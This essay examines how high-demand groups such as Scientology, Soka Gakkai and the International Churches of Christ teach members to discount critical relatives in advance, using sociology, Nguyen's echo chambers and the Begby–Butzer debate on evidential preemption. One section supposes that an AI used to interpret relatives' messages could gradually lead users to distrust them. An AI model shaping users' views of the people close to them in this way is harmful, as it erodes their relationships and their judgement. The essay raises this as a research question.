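# Discrediting outside critics in advance instead of cutting contact, in high-demand groups and with AI advisors

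## Cutting off outsiders and discounting what they say

High-demand groups, religious or not, ask for great commitment and claim authority over much of a member's life. Members often have relatives or friends who disagree with the group, and some of them will say so. Suppose two members each have a sister who thinks the group is doing harm. The group's leaders forbid the first member to phone her sister. The second member has friendly calls with her sister every week, but a teacher has already told her that her sister will object because she is frightened and has never studied the teaching, and that families always react like this at the start. When the sister does object, the member already has an explanation that doesn't assume the sister might be right.

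Forbidding the calls is an example of severing, which means ending or sharply reducing contact with people in a member's life who do not share the group's view (outside ties). Giving the explanation before the call is pre-emptive reframing, which means teaching someone, before a critic speaks, to see the criticism as hostile, ignorant, predicted or spiritually caused. Families notice severing because the calls stop, but they may not notice pre-emptive reframing, since the member still comes to dinner and listens.

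### Why outside ties matter to conversion

Sociologists studied outside ties because they wanted to know why some people convert to an obscure and unpopular faith while others, who seem just as likely to, do not. Lofland and Stark (1965) answered this in *Becoming a World-Saver* with a model that many later researchers started from, and the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls it the most often cited in the history of research on conversion. They based the model on a small group on the American West Coast, an early branch of the Unification Church, which expected God to restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Observation from inside the group ran from early 1962 to mid-1963, by which time it had 21 converts. Lofland and Stark had information on every part of the model for 15 of them.

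The model has seven conditions. Three describe the person before any contact with the group: feeling a lasting and acute tension, habitually looking to religion for solutions where others might look to psychiatry or politics, and seeing oneself as a religious seeker. In the other four, the person meets the group at a turning point in life, has or forms an affectionate bond with at least one member, has attachments outside the group that are "absent or neutralized", and, to become a fully active member, spends time with other believers daily or even hourly.

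In Lofland and Stark's account, recruits grew fond of members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or odd, and final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the teaching to America, recalled that in Korea she had felt at one with the group before she could agree with its message. Ties to people outside the group matter for the same reason, because they can hold a person back. One recruit, a newly married student at the local state university, had begun to speak up for the doctrine, but his wife tried to accept it and could not. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and months passed before he lost the belief.

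"Absent or neutralized" covers some very different lives. Several converts had recently moved, or had fallen out with distant families, and had nobody close enough to notice a conversion in progress. Others had friends who were religious seekers themselves and who urged them on. One German immigrant was strongly attached to his mother but did not write to her about the group until months after he had made up his mind. (She disowned him.)

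A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote home with a long, plain account of the movement. Some weeks later the soldier's mother replied, using the word "fanatic" and saying she was praying that time would show how fruitless the chosen path was. The soldier describes reading this as "the deepest hurt I had ever experienced", but then reflects that other members had given things up and met a similar rejection, as had "our beloved Master", and that the soldier could now know a little of that rejection. The soldier comes to treat the letter as a lesson in why "many are called but few are chosen" and in how shallow human concern for God is. The account closes with sayings of Miss Lee's that the soldier had learned before the letter came, among them "You shall be tested", and the soldier remarks on only now beginning to grasp their significance.

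The soldier's account is only one case, written by a new believer in the group's own vocabulary. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, warn that converts' stories may be products of the conversion and poor guides to its causes. The account shows that the group offered an interpretation of parental disapproval and that a member accepted it, but it cannot show that the soldier would have left without that interpretation.

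Still, nobody in this episode cut anyone off. The soldier started the correspondence, opened the reply and was hurt by it, but a mother's disapproval had come to mean something different. Neutralizing a tie means stopping it from pulling a person away from the group. Ending contact can do this, but so can living far away, keeping quiet until the decision is made, or having an interpretation of the disapproval ready.

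Later writers have tended to treat cutting off outsiders and discounting what they say as the same thing. Greil and Rudy compared ten case studies and counted outside ties as absent or neutralized in six of them, but they use "neutralization" and "severing" interchangeably. They include one of the six groups only because its members never had many close ties. We can't tell from such a count whether members stopped seeing their families or still saw them but were no longer influenced by them.

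The married student is another complication, because his wife did not argue him out of the doctrine. He left still half believing it. He was tied to her by affection, which an explanation of why outsiders object does not obviously weaken. It may do so indirectly. The soldier's interpretation addressed the hurt as well as the argument, by treating a mother's rejection as something shared with the "beloved Master". But a group could get a member to discount what someone says without getting him to stop caring what that person feels.

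### Physical, social and ideological encapsulation

Sociologists use "encapsulation" for the ways a group shields its members from contrary influence. *Therapeutic Drug Communities as Social Cocoons* (Rudy and Greil, 1981) divides it into three kinds, drawing on published studies and memoirs of residential programmes for people addicted to narcotics, such as Synanon, which opened in 1958, and Daytop Village. The programmes had little or no theology, but they asked for total allegiance and aimed to replace members' old identities with new ones.

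Physical encapsulation uses boundaries and barriers. New residents at Daytop could not have visits from friends or family, or send or receive letters or phone calls. Social encapsulation controls how members spend their time and with whom. At Odyssey House, newcomers spent their first 72 hours with an assigned "buddy". Daytop did not let residents spend time alone, and it strongly discouraged newcomers from talking to one another in case they reinforced each other's doubts. Ideological encapsulation shapes members' attitude toward their contacts with outsiders and gives them a distinct worldview through which to interpret those contacts.

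Pre-emptive reframing is a form of ideological encapsulation. Rudy and Greil illustrate physical and social encapsulation at length and the ideological kind hardly at all, though one passage they quote about Daytop comes close. It says every resident is supposed to have crossed "a moral divide" that separates him from his old life and from the people still in it. The soldier in Oklahoma is a fuller example. The mother's letter got through because the soldier was far from the group's communal houses on the West Coast, with no senior member to check the post, but the soldier still interpreted it as the group would. Ideological encapsulation has a practical advantage over walls and chaperones, which take staff and money and stop working when members go home for a holiday, because members still hold the group's beliefs about why their mothers disapprove when they visit them.

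Daytop also discredited residents to their families in advance. Staff told families to hang up if a resident phoned and to return unopened any letter he smuggled out. If he came home with stories of abuse at the Village, they were to treat his contrite manner as something addicts fake well and shut the door in his face. These warnings helped keep residents cut off from their families.

Encapsulation is not inherently sinister. A heroin user's outside ties may include the people who supply the drug, and addicts do sometimes lie to their families. The Daytop advice is troubling because it would discredit a resident who was telling the truth just as effectively as one who was lying.

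### Voices that go unheard and voices that go untrusted

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws a similar distinction for communities of belief in general, and objects that people use the two terms in the title as synonyms. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, though nobody has to intend this. To adapt Nguyen's example, someone whose online friends are all professors of aesthetics will be well informed about opera and ballet but may not notice that their country is sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, members may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them.

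Under Nguyen's full definition, an echo chamber is a community that creates a large gap in trust between members and non-members by discrediting outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest while raising the standing of insiders. Membership also requires agreement with some core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. This makes the echo chamber stable, because a member who began to trust the critics would already be giving up a belief that membership requires. Nguyen takes much of this from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who offered listeners counter-explanations of opposing views that also undermined the character of anyone who held them.

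Bubbles and echo chambers call for different remedies. Hearing a missed argument can be enough to change the mind of someone in a bubble, because they have no standing reason to reject it. Someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to reject the source, so they give the argument little weight. If the leaders predicted the argument, it may even count in their favour, an effect that the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizza restaurant held child slaves. A believer named Edgar Welch entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no children and gave himself up. Other believers on his forum concluded that he was a paid actor, and they would have dismissed more evidence of the same sort in the same way.

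Measuring contact is therefore also a poor way to detect an echo chamber. In several studies of media use, researchers found that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same sites, and took this as evidence against both bubbles and echo chambers. Nguyen answers that it counts only against bubbles. Similarly, in the case of the two sisters, a researcher who logged phone calls would identify the sister who is not allowed to make any but miss the one who rings home every week.

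Distrust of outsiders can be correct. Nguyen observes that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to think most people corrupt and hostile to the truth. An echo chamber is at fault because it discredits people for being outsiders, whether or not they are reliable. Nguyen also remarks on how closely echo chambers resemble the traditional picture of cult indoctrination, but concedes in a footnote that some theorists, especially in religious studies and sociology, have resisted that picture, and adds that the argument does not depend on it. Whether high-demand groups really hold members this way therefore remains an empirical question.

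Nguyen thinks that exposure to facts alone is useless, but that contact can still help. Derek Black grew up as the heir apparent of an American white nationalist family and had a radio following as a teenager. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, invited Black to Shabbat dinners and over time won Black's trust. Black eventually renounced the movement. If trust in an outsider is the way out, the member who still phones her sister has kept a chance to leave that the member who was cut off has lost. Pre-emptive reframing may be harder to spot than severing contact, but it may also be easier to undo while the calls continue.

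### The question about AI

All of these cases involve a community with a position to defend. An AI interpreter, meaning an AI that a person regularly uses to explain what other people said, meant or wanted, need not have one. Suppose someone pastes in a message from their sister and asks what is behind it. The AI might answer, perhaps correctly, that the sister sounds anxious, envious or controlling. The first such explanation isn't pre-emptive, because it comes after the message. But by the tenth, the person may have a settled view of the sister before she next writes. Using an AI this way might lead people to discount what those close to them say, as pre-emptive reframing does, while all of those relationships continue. If so, it could happen without a doctrine and without anybody intending it.

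The evidence on that question is uneven. Doctrinal texts record what groups teach their members about critics, but the teaching may have little effect on the people who hear it. Theoretical work can help identify when a warning about critics should weaken their criticism. Field studies follow real members who kept their families and friends, but these members chose to join and often describe their experiences afterwards. Experiments provide the cleanest test of cause because researchers can give a warning to some people and withhold it from others, but the critic is usually a stranger rather than a relative, and the experiment lasts an hour rather than years. Records of AI use come closest to the case at issue. They show what people ask about each other and what the models reply, but seldom how users' later conversations with the people they asked about went.

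## What groups teach members about critics in advance

A teacher can prepare a member for her sister's objection in several ways. He can predict the objection, so that it seems to confirm the teaching when it comes. He can describe a type of person who objects from bad motives and let the member conclude that her sister is one. Or he can attribute the objection to a spiritual force working through the sister, which lets the member keep thinking well of her sister. Groups that share an explanation may still give opposite advice about contact, with some urging members to cherish a critical relative and others telling them to keep away.

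### Opposition foretold

The best-known predictions of this sort are in the New Testament. In Matthew 10:34-36, Jesus warns the twelve disciples as he sends them out that "a man's foes shall be they of his own household". In John 15:18-20, he tells them that the world hated him before it hated them, and that people who persecuted him will persecute them too. Second Timothy 3:12 extends the warning to everyone who lives a godly life in Christ, saying they "shall suffer persecution". A new Christian may hear these verses in the first week or not for years, and most churches that read them aloud do not regard members' relatives as foes. None of the three passages forbids contact with people who object.

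A convert who believes that all godly people suffer persecution might doubt her own godliness if nobody opposes her. Nichiren, a thirteenth-century Japanese priest who revered the Lotus Sutra above other Buddhist scriptures, reasoned similarly about his own teaching. In a 1276 letter to two brothers, quoted in World Tribune's *Remaining Undaunted by Devilish Functions*, he wrote that anyone who spreads the teaching will meet devils "without fail", and that otherwise "there would be no way of knowing that this is the correct teaching". By this reasoning, a follower should be reassured by her family's hostility and worried if she meets no opposition.

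The *World Tribune* is the newspaper of SGI-USA, the American branch of Soka Gakkai, a lay Buddhist movement that follows Nichiren. The movement has an estimated 12 million adherents in 192 countries, according to RE:Online's *Soka Gakkai*, a guide for teachers of religious education. Members' main practice is chanting. They learn Nichiren's prediction as the "three obstacles and four devils", which SGI-USA's *The Basics of Nichiren Buddhism* (2024) explains to beginners. The obstacles are a person's own greed, anger and foolishness; the effects of wrongs done in this life, such as opposition from a spouse or children; and the effects of past lives, such as opposition from parents or rulers. The devils are disharmony of body and mind, earthly desires again, death (including a fellow believer's death, if it makes a member doubt), and a "devil king" who typically works through people with power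 or influence over the believer.

SGI-USA expects these obstacles because it teaches that deep change meets resistance, as a moving boat raises waves against its hull. On this view, obstacles appear because the practice is working, and when they do, Nichiren says, "the wise will rejoice while the foolish will retreat". *What Are Devils in Buddhism?*, a World Tribune article from February 2026, adds that devilish functions can also take the form of comfort, praise or the influence of people one respects. With scolding parents, dead friends, bad temper and kind words all included, the list covers almost anything that might put a person off chanting.

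People can encounter this doctrine before they join. The movement's introductory exam in the United States has 20 multiple-choice questions and is open to guests. SGI-USA (2024) published 46 review questions for it, four of them about obstacles. One asks why a person who upholds the correct teaching faces obstacles, and another has candidates fill in what the wise and the foolish will do.

None of this includes an instruction to avoid relatives. For a believer whose parents criticise the practice, World Tribune's *I enjoy and benefit from my Buddhist practice* recommends treasuring them and not arguing about religion, because arguing "won't create any value". Its model is the brothers Munenaka and Munenaga Ikegami, to whom Nichiren wrote. Their father followed a rival priest, twice disowned the elder brother for his faith, and tempted the younger with the inheritance. A disowned man in those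 days lost his income and reputation as well as his property. The brothers kept their faith and continued to treasure their father, and in 1278, after some two decades, he converted.

Daisaku Ikeda, Soka Gakkai's third president, made the same argument in a 1968 editorial that appears in Soka Gakkai's *Our Own Human Revolution Is the Key to Achieving Family Harmony*. Ikeda wrote that intense opposition from family is "just a test of faith" and will certainly end once the believer has grown into a truly fine member of the family and of society. A member who accepts this is prepared to see her parents' continued objections as part of the test, and any softening as a result of her practice. She also has a reason to visit them often, because she believes that her faith will lead to their happiness. The doctrine makes her less likely to cut contact, but it also leads her to discount what her parents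 say, and the newspaper's advice never includes asking whether they might be right.

### Spiritual causes

In his letter to the Ikegami brothers, Nichiren also explains why relatives object. He writes that the devil king has made wives and children into "shackles", and takes possession of their bodies to lead husbands and parents astray (reproduced on the blog *Learning from the Gosho*, 2008). The devil king also "possesses fathers and mothers, and makes them reproach their filially devoted children". On this account, the father's reproaches are not really his own, so his sons would have no reason to listen even if he is a decent man and sincerely worried.

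SGI-USA now reads this figuratively. The 2026 article describes devils as "inner forces" that weaken faith and can work in ourselves or in others. SGI-USA teaches beginners that spouses, children and parents "do not in themselves constitute obstacles and devils" and become obstacles only when a believer's own life force is too weak to withstand their influence. The advice about critical parents likewise points out that Nichiren never called the brothers' father a devil, only someone whom devilish functions were using. This is kinder to the father but gives his objection no more weight. A believer moved by what her father says now has to count that as her own weakness.

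The case of the married student who left the early Unification Church group while still half believing its message suggests why a group might prefer this sort of explanation to an insult. If the group tells a young husband that his wife is malicious, he may take her side, but if it tells him that something is working through her, he can discount her objections and still love her.

Other groups have used the same idea to justify keeping away from outsiders. In *Awesome Families*, Jenkins (2005) reports that many former members of the International Churches of Christ recalled that people in the church had coached them to "keep a distance" from parents and siblings whom "Satan" might be using to lure them out. This Christian movement formally began in Massachusetts in 1979 and baptised more than 100,000 people before it fell apart in 2003–2004. Jenkins, whose stepbrother had joined, observed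 a New England congregation of 300 between 1995 and 2000, interviewed more than fifty of its members and nine people who had left the movement, and analysed over forty testimonies by ex-members.

One woman wrote that she had come to believe the harder the trial, the more faithful she was before God. Others in the church kept telling her that her husband was dangerous and that the couple's troubles would have come even if she had not joined. By her account, then, she had reasons to welcome the conflict, to distrust her husband and not to blame the church.

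These accounts come from former members, and Jenkins took some of them from a collection edited by critics of the movement. Jenkins notes that they closely resemble the rhetoric of anti-cult campaigners. Current members talked about their families differently. Many wanted to bring relatives into the church and meant to keep trying, and they said the church helped them understand why a mother or brother could not "open their hearts to the church". This explanation is much milder than blaming Satan, but a mother who disagreed with the church would find either one hard to argue against.

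### Labels for critics

Soka Gakkai uses labels as well as predictions, and these labels place the fault in the critic's character. Its "three powerful enemies", which come from the Lotus Sutra, are arrogant lay people, arrogant priests and arrogant false sages who turn the authorities against believers. According to SGI-USA's *Faith for Overcoming Obstacles* (2022), all three believe they are better than others. One of the exam questions applies the idea to a modern opponent, Nikken Abe, leader of the priesthood from which Soka Gakkai separated in 1991. It likens him to a priest of Nichiren's day whom it calls "a prime example of an enemy of the Lotus Sutra".

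In network marketing, where distributors earn money by recruiting other distributors as well as by selling, "negative people" and "dream stealers" are familiar names for friends and relatives who doubt that the business will pay. These labels don't show that the doubts are mistaken. Recruits have many chances to absorb a company's outlook. *Amway as Neoliberal Religious Tradition* (2021) describes how lower-level distributors at Amway, one of the largest of these companies, had to buy company-produced material to learn how to build their business. The company also encouraged them to attend regular conferences. But the labels are informal and don't have to end a friendship, and a friend who doubts the business may still buy its products.

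The Church of Scientology has much more formal labels. Its *Basic Terms and Definitions* defines a suppressive person as someone who "seeks to suppress, or squash, any betterment activity or group". A potential trouble source is someone connected to a suppressive person and adversely affected by them. The category includes anyone with close ties, such as marriage or family, to a person of "known antagonism to betterment activities". Scientologists regard Scientology as a betterment activity, so a woman whose husband is known to oppose it can qualify as a potential trouble source whatever his reasons. The definition of a suppressive person also supplies a motive for his opposition, since it describes such a person as "terrified of anyone becoming stronger or more able". An illustration shows someone telling a woman on her way to night school to stop wasting her time, because people can't get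 any better than they are.

The Church of Scientology's *The Antisocial Personality* puts antisocial personalities at about 2.5 percent of the population, and its examples include Adolf Hitler and Genghis Khan. The Church said in a statement in Bustle's *What Is Disconnection in Scientology?* that it did not believe there were many of them. At 2.5 percent, though, a person with forty relatives, friends and colleagues would know one on average.

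Unlike Nichiren's followers, who wait for opposition to arrive, a Scientologist may start looking for a suppressive person before anybody has criticised anything. A potential trouble source "roller-coasters", doing well and then badly, and may fall ill or have accidents. The Church treats a person's mistakes as evidence that a suppressive person is nearby. Elsewhere in its handbook, it attributes all illness, to a greater or lesser degree, and all "foul-ups" to being a potential trouble source. A Scientologist who has a run of bad luck therefore has a reason to look for a suppressive person among her acquaintances.

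These definitions are part of a course in the Church's online handbook, which anyone can read. Members learn more in another course, about suppressive persons and potential trouble sources, which a former Scientologist named Claire described to the journalist Tony Ortega (2013).

### Handle or disconnect

Once Scientologists identify a member as a potential trouble source, that member either "handles" the antagonistic person, usually by smoothing things over through communication, or "disconnects" by ending communication altogether. The Church's handbook sets out a simple version of this procedure for whoever is helping the member.

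The helper first gives the member basic material to study that explains the terms "PTS" (potential trouble source) and "suppressive". According to the handbook, some members recognise the source of their difficulties at this point. The member then talks about the illness, accident or other trouble that he thinks suppression may have caused. He usually describes something recent, so the helper asks when he first remembers having the problem, and then who the suppressive person was. The member usually answers promptly and names someone he still knows.

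The helper waits until then to ask whether he wants to handle or disconnect. A dramatic break would make "the sparks" fly, so if the member can't see how to disconnect, the helper persuades him to start gently. He might answer his mail, write the person a friendly "good roads, good weather" note, or look honestly at how he turned the person from affectionate to hostile. The helper later checks on him and coaches him.

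The helper asks who it was only after the member has learned that his trouble comes from a suppressive person, so the question presupposes that there is one. The person the member names may not have said anything critical for years.

Claire's account of "good roads and fair weather" is less warm than the handbook's. The idea is literally to discuss only the roads and the weather. Claire said that if someone in her life were antagonistic, she would be drilled on keeping her conversations with them to social topics and away from touchy ones. Another former member told Ortega that the next step in the handling is to give the person "factual data about Scientology". Claire's description of the notes is compatible with the handbook's, since a note about the weather can be warm. A sister who received one might well think that things were improving because she was back in touch, but she would have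 lost the chance to say what worried her.

The member has a strong incentive to settle the matter one way or the other. Under the Church of Scientology's *HCO Policy Letter of 23 December 1965RB* (1965), a potential trouble source "may receive no processing until the situation is handled". Processing, also called auditing, is the counselling through which Scientologists make spiritual progress. The press report *Outside Critics Are Unacceptable* quotes an order to a member, Fred Lennox, whose sister had been criticising Scientology on the internet. It was the second "situation" involving her in eight months. The order told Lennox to handle her or disconnect from her. If he did neither, he would be formally declared a potential trouble source and barred from courses and counselling.

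Scientology's disconnection policy took shape in the mid-1960s. The sociologist Massimo Introvigne recounts in *The Origins of Disconnection* that a 1964 letter from L. Ron Hubbard, Scientology's founder, only barred potential trouble sources from auditing. In a 1965 letter, Hubbard told those who wished to stay in Scientology to "reform" the suppressive person or disconnect from them, and he explicitly included husbands, wives and parents. Members had to make honest efforts at reform first. If these failed, they had to announce the disconnection publicly, take any civil action it required, such as separation or divorce, and cut off all further communication.

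Hubbard provided a milder remedy, a separation order for a fixed period, for cases where one spouse was harming the other but had no quarrel with Scientology. Between 1966 and 1968, some members also wrote formal letters of disconnection to their families. The Church later acknowledged that these letters had "in some cases caused upsets". Introvigne blames the letters on overzealous members or their auditors and thinks Hubbard disliked the practice. The Church later revised its rules on disconnection several times.

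Whether members have to try handling a relative before cutting contact depends largely on whether the relative counts as merely antagonistic or as suppressive. Ex-Scientology Kids, a website critical of the Church, quotes a passage in which Hubbard says that if a member really is connected to a suppressive person, trying to handle that person will get the member nowhere, and "the answer is to sever the connection".

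The main dispute is whether the Church of Scientology requires anyone to disconnect. The Church's *What is disconnection?* describes disconnection as a last resort and a "self-determined decision" that exercises every person's right not to communicate. The same page compares it to putting a criminal in prison. *More Scientology Lies About Disconnection*, by Mike Rinder, quotes a Church statement that no policy "requires Church members to disconnect from anyone", least of all from relatives who simply have different beliefs. Rinder, a former senior Scientologist who became one of the Church's best-known critics, insists that there is such a policy. His *Scientology Disconnection* cites a 1983 bulletin that makes failing or refusing to disconnect from a suppressive person a suppressive act itself.

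The Church's own documents support Rinder on this point. The Church of Scientology explains elsewhere that it officially labels someone suppressive so that others "will know not to associate with him". Introvigne, who is more sympathetic to the Church, observes that a member could always stay in contact with the relative and leave Scientology. Disconnection is self-determined in that sense, but a member who refuses it gives up what the Church regards as her route to spiritual freedom. A Scientologist calls disconnection a last resort, while Rinder, in *Disconnection Scientology's Spin*, calls it a first resort. The policies are less help in settling that disagreement, which would require counting cases.

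Hubbard evidently thought that labelling a hostile relative was not enough to neutralise their influence, or Scientology would have had little need for disconnection. In the 1965 letter, he describes members "confused by emotional ties" who would give up neither Scientology nor the relative who opposed it, and he warns that those who make no determined move "eventually succumb". These members knew the doctrine, but Hubbard thought the relationship was influencing them more. He had an interest in blaming relatives when auditing failed, so the letter is weak evidence about what actually went wrong. But it does show that he did not trust Scientology's elaborate theory of critics to work while contact continued.

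Straus (1986), a sociologist who had been a Scientologist from 1968 to 1970, describes in *Scientology "Ethics"* the Church's system for correcting members who break its norms. Its stages include Liability, Doubt, Enemy and Treason, and each has a set of steps for recovering from it. The system rests on the theory that people's conduct follows from the group they identify with. Someone in Doubt is loosening her allegiance to one group and drifting into the networks and perspectives of another, so the remedy addresses her loyalties. Lofland and Stark had similarly described conversion as coming to accept the opinions of one's friends. An official who holds this theory would see a member's affectionate husband as a danger even if his arguments were poor.

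### When the opposition is real

Groups that warn members about persecution can point to real cases. According to RE:Online, Japan's government pressed small sects to merge with larger ones during the Second World War so that it could control them more easily, and Soka Gakkai refused. In 1943 the authorities arrested its founder, Tsunesaburo Makiguchi, and his disciple Josei Toda on charges of lèse-majesté. Makiguchi died in a Tokyo detention centre on 18 November 1944, aged 73. The movement's official history, which RE:Online quotes, attributes his death to "bad treatment, malnutrition and old age". Toda left prison in July 1945.

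Makiguchi understood his imprisonment through the doctrine of the three obstacles and four devils, which American beginners now study for their exam. In his last letter from prison, quoted in World Tribune's *To Our Future Division Members*, he called their appearance "only natural". The danger was real, and a believer who was arrested was better off having expected it. A movement whose founder died in prison has good reason to keep teaching members to expect opposition and not be frightened by it.

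The same list also covers a worried mother. Being jailed for refusing to conform doesn't show a man whether his beliefs are true, and courage may be all he needs in response. But if his mother has noticed that he is exhausted, short of money or no longer himself, she may be telling him something he ought to know. If he has learned to treat both as "obstacles", he will resist her concern when he should listen to it.

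Opposition can also be real and deserved. Many university officials banned the International Churches of Christ from their campuses, citing deceptive recruiting and an authoritarian structure. A student who had learned to expect persecution could see the ban as more of it, but would still need to ask whether the recruiting had been deceptive. Critics can also be careless, which can confirm a member's expectation that outsiders will be unfair. Straus complained that, with one major exception, the literature on Scientology was more concerned with debunking it than with understanding it.

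### From the text to the member

None of these texts shows how members use the teaching. A guest who passes SGI-USA's exam may have shown only that she can complete a sentence by Nichiren about the wise and the foolish. She may have forgotten it by the time her father calls to criticize the group, or she may apply it to a bad week at work and never to his criticism.

Published doctrine can also differ from what members hear in private. The Church of Scientology's handbook advises members to send a difficult relative a friendly note. According to a former member, someone might first drill the member on what to say, which the handbook doesn't mention.

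## Whether a warning about critics can rationally weaken their criticism

Suppose a member's sister calls and tells her that the group is harming her, and the member remembers her teacher's remark that families always react like this at the start. She ends the call as sure of the group as she was before. Sensible people often discount a critic on the word of someone they trust, so her response doesn't show that the group has taught her to reason badly. If she is reasoning well from what her teacher told her, urging her to think harder won't help, and her family would do better to ask why she trusts him.

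### From trusting a claim to trusting a warning

In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), Begby describes a speaker who makes a claim and adds that the listener will probably meet evidence against it later. The speaker suggests that this evidence is misleading, or that he has already allowed for it, so the listener will have little need to change her mind. His aim isn't to make her cautious. By contrast, a surgeon doesn't preempt contrary evidence by telling a patient that some colleagues would advise against an operation and that the patient should hear them out.

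*Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes one of Begby's examples before attacking Begby's argument. In 2015 the American television host Bill O'Reilly told viewers that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly said Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but that the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. In the quoted passage, O'Reilly gives no evidence against the recession as a cause. Begby thinks this technique lets speakers avoid giving any, because predicting an argument makes them seem to have dealt with it already.

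Begby argues that a listener who accepts such a warning may be reasoning well. Applied to the member and her teacher, the argument goes like this:

1. The member has good reason to take her teacher's word that the group's practice will do her good.
2. Whatever gives her good reason to take his word also gives her good reason to trust his judgement of the evidence about the practice as a whole.
3. When he warns her that her sister will object and will be wrong, he is telling her how he judges one part of that evidence.
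4. She therefore has good reason to accept the warning, and when her sister does object, she need not become much less confident.

Begby repeats the argument in a chapter of the same title in *Prejudice* (2021), concluding that whenever it is rational to accept what someone says, it is also rational to accept the warning that comes with it. The claim covers what people ought to believe as well as what they are inclined to believe, and Begby extends it to cults. If the dominant voices around a person can use this technique, the person may come to believe them without any flaw of "intellectual character".

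The speaker may still be doing something wrong. Begby uses "epistemic grooming" for the manipulation that becomes possible once a speaker can protect an audience against evidence it has not yet seen. But Begby also thinks that these warnings can guide people through evidence too complicated for them to sort out alone. An oncologist might tell a new patient that she will soon read about people who cured themselves by diet, and that she won't hear from those who tried it and died. This warning has the same form as the teacher's, but the oncologist gives the patient a reason she can think through herself, and warns her about strangers she has no other way of judging.

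### A sister's objection in numbers

Probabilities make it easier to see what a warning would have to do. Suppose the member has not been warned about anything and, before her sister objects to the group, is 70% confident that it is sound, meaning that its teaching is broadly true and that belonging to it is good for her. Because her sister worries easily, the member thinks there was a 30% chance that she would object to a sound group, and an 80% chance that she would object to an unsound one.

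Of 1,000 members in this position, 700 would belong to sound groups, and 210 of those would hear an objection. The other 300 would belong to unsound groups, and 240 of those would hear one. Of the 450 members who hear an objection, then, 210, or 47%, would be in sound groups. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, the member's confidence should therefore fall from 70% to 47%.

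How far her confidence should fall depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the objection if the group is sound divided by its probability if the group is unsound. Here it is 0.3 divided by 0.8, or 0.375. A ratio below 1 should lower her confidence, and a ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged.

A warning can weaken the objection by raising the 0.3 probability that the sister would object to a sound group. Suppose the teacher persuades the member that this probability is 0.8, the same as for an unsound group. Then 560 of the 700 members in sound groups hear an objection, as do the same 240 in unsound groups, so 70% of the 800 members who hear one are in sound groups. Hearing the same objection from her sister should therefore leave the member no less confident in her group than she was before.

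The arithmetic is correct. The member may be wrong to accept the new figure, but it isn't absurd. Families have objected to sons joining the army and daughters entering convents, and some of those children were glad they went. She could try to find out whether relatives object to nearly every demanding commitment. If they do, their objections are weak evidence against this one.

Begby also argues, correctly, that evidence someone fully expects can't change her mind much when it arrives, and that a warning makes an objection expected. If the member is 90% sure that her sister will object, then 900 of the 1,000 imaginary members hear an objection and 100 do not. Even if all of those 100 are in sound groups, so are 600 of the 900, so the mere fact that her sister objects can't lower her confidence that her group is sound below 67%. But this argument covers only the moment when her sister speaks,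 and the member has also had to decide what to make of the warning.

### What a warning gives away

Butzer accepts that such warnings persuade people but argues that the warnings themselves give people little reason to be persuaded. If a man asks a stranger for the time and she says it is two o'clock, he has good reason to believe her. If she adds that other people may tell him it is four, he should trust her less, because he has just learned that people disagree about the time.

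Begby's answer to cases of this kind is that nobody has an obvious motive for misleading a stranger about the time, so the warning is merely odd. Begby expects evidential preemption to work best where people already assume antagonism, as they do in politics. Butzer therefore uses a political example, the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. One passer-by says that the Court should have respected precedent, but that others will defend the decision. A second passer-by then defends it. Butzer argues that it would be absurd to ignore the second person, and even more absurd to trust the first one more for having predicted the disagreement.

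A professor of constitutional law could say the same words to better effect. Someone who heard her could reasonably pay little attention to television pundits or people in a bar, because she is more likely than they are to be right about constitutional law. But a listener who knew this could discount them just as much without her warning. The warning would not justify ignoring an equally eminent colleague. If she said that other professors of constitutional law would disagree, she would be revealing that the experts are divided.

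On Butzer's view, then, the listener should lose confidence when she hears the warning. Begby is right that she need not lose much more when the critic speaks, but only because she has taken the loss already. Suppose the teacher tells the member simply that her sister will object, and the member is sure that he would know this whether or not the group was sound. She has learned nothing new about why sisters object, so her original figures of 0.3 and 0.8 still stand. She should drop to 47% that evening and stay there when the phone rings. (Butzer ends by assuring readers that any defence Begby mounts "will fail", which is itself a small piece of evidential preemption.)

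High-demand groups usually predict an objection and also say that the critic is frightened, arrogant, suppressive or under the influence of a devil. Begby calls this preemption by source discrediting, and Butzer explicitly sets it aside to focus on warnings that only acknowledge disagreement. The difference matters because a claim about the critic can be informative. If a member's sister has panicked at every decision the member ever made, the member should give her latest alarm less weight, and a teacher who reminded the member of this history would be helping.

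Even so, a group can't make criticism harmless just by warning members first, because a member should ask why the teacher needed to bring it up. A group that often alarms families has more use for such a warning than one that seldom does. Suppose that 40% of sound groups and 90% of unsound ones give it. Of the 1,000 members, 280 in sound groups and 270 in unsound groups then hear the warning, so hearing it should lower her confidence that her group is sound from 70% to 51%. If she also accepts what the warning says about sisters, her sister's objection won't lower it any more. Her confidence ends up four points higher than if her sister had objected and nobody had warned her. These percentages are invented, and the warning would not lower her confidence if sound and unsound groups gave it equally often.

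Begby's critics have also asked why it should matter which warning comes first. Butzer recounts a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly in which two equally good experts, Smith and Jones, are each ready to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one a person meets first. Kelly thinks it irrational for the person's belief to depend on the coin toss. Begby agrees, and also accepts that a warning adds nothing if the listener already knows which expert is better. But Begby still defends the case in which the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones, because without the warning she might have taken Jones seriously. Butzer replies that learning that an apparently sincere person disagrees must still carry some weight, though perhaps not much.

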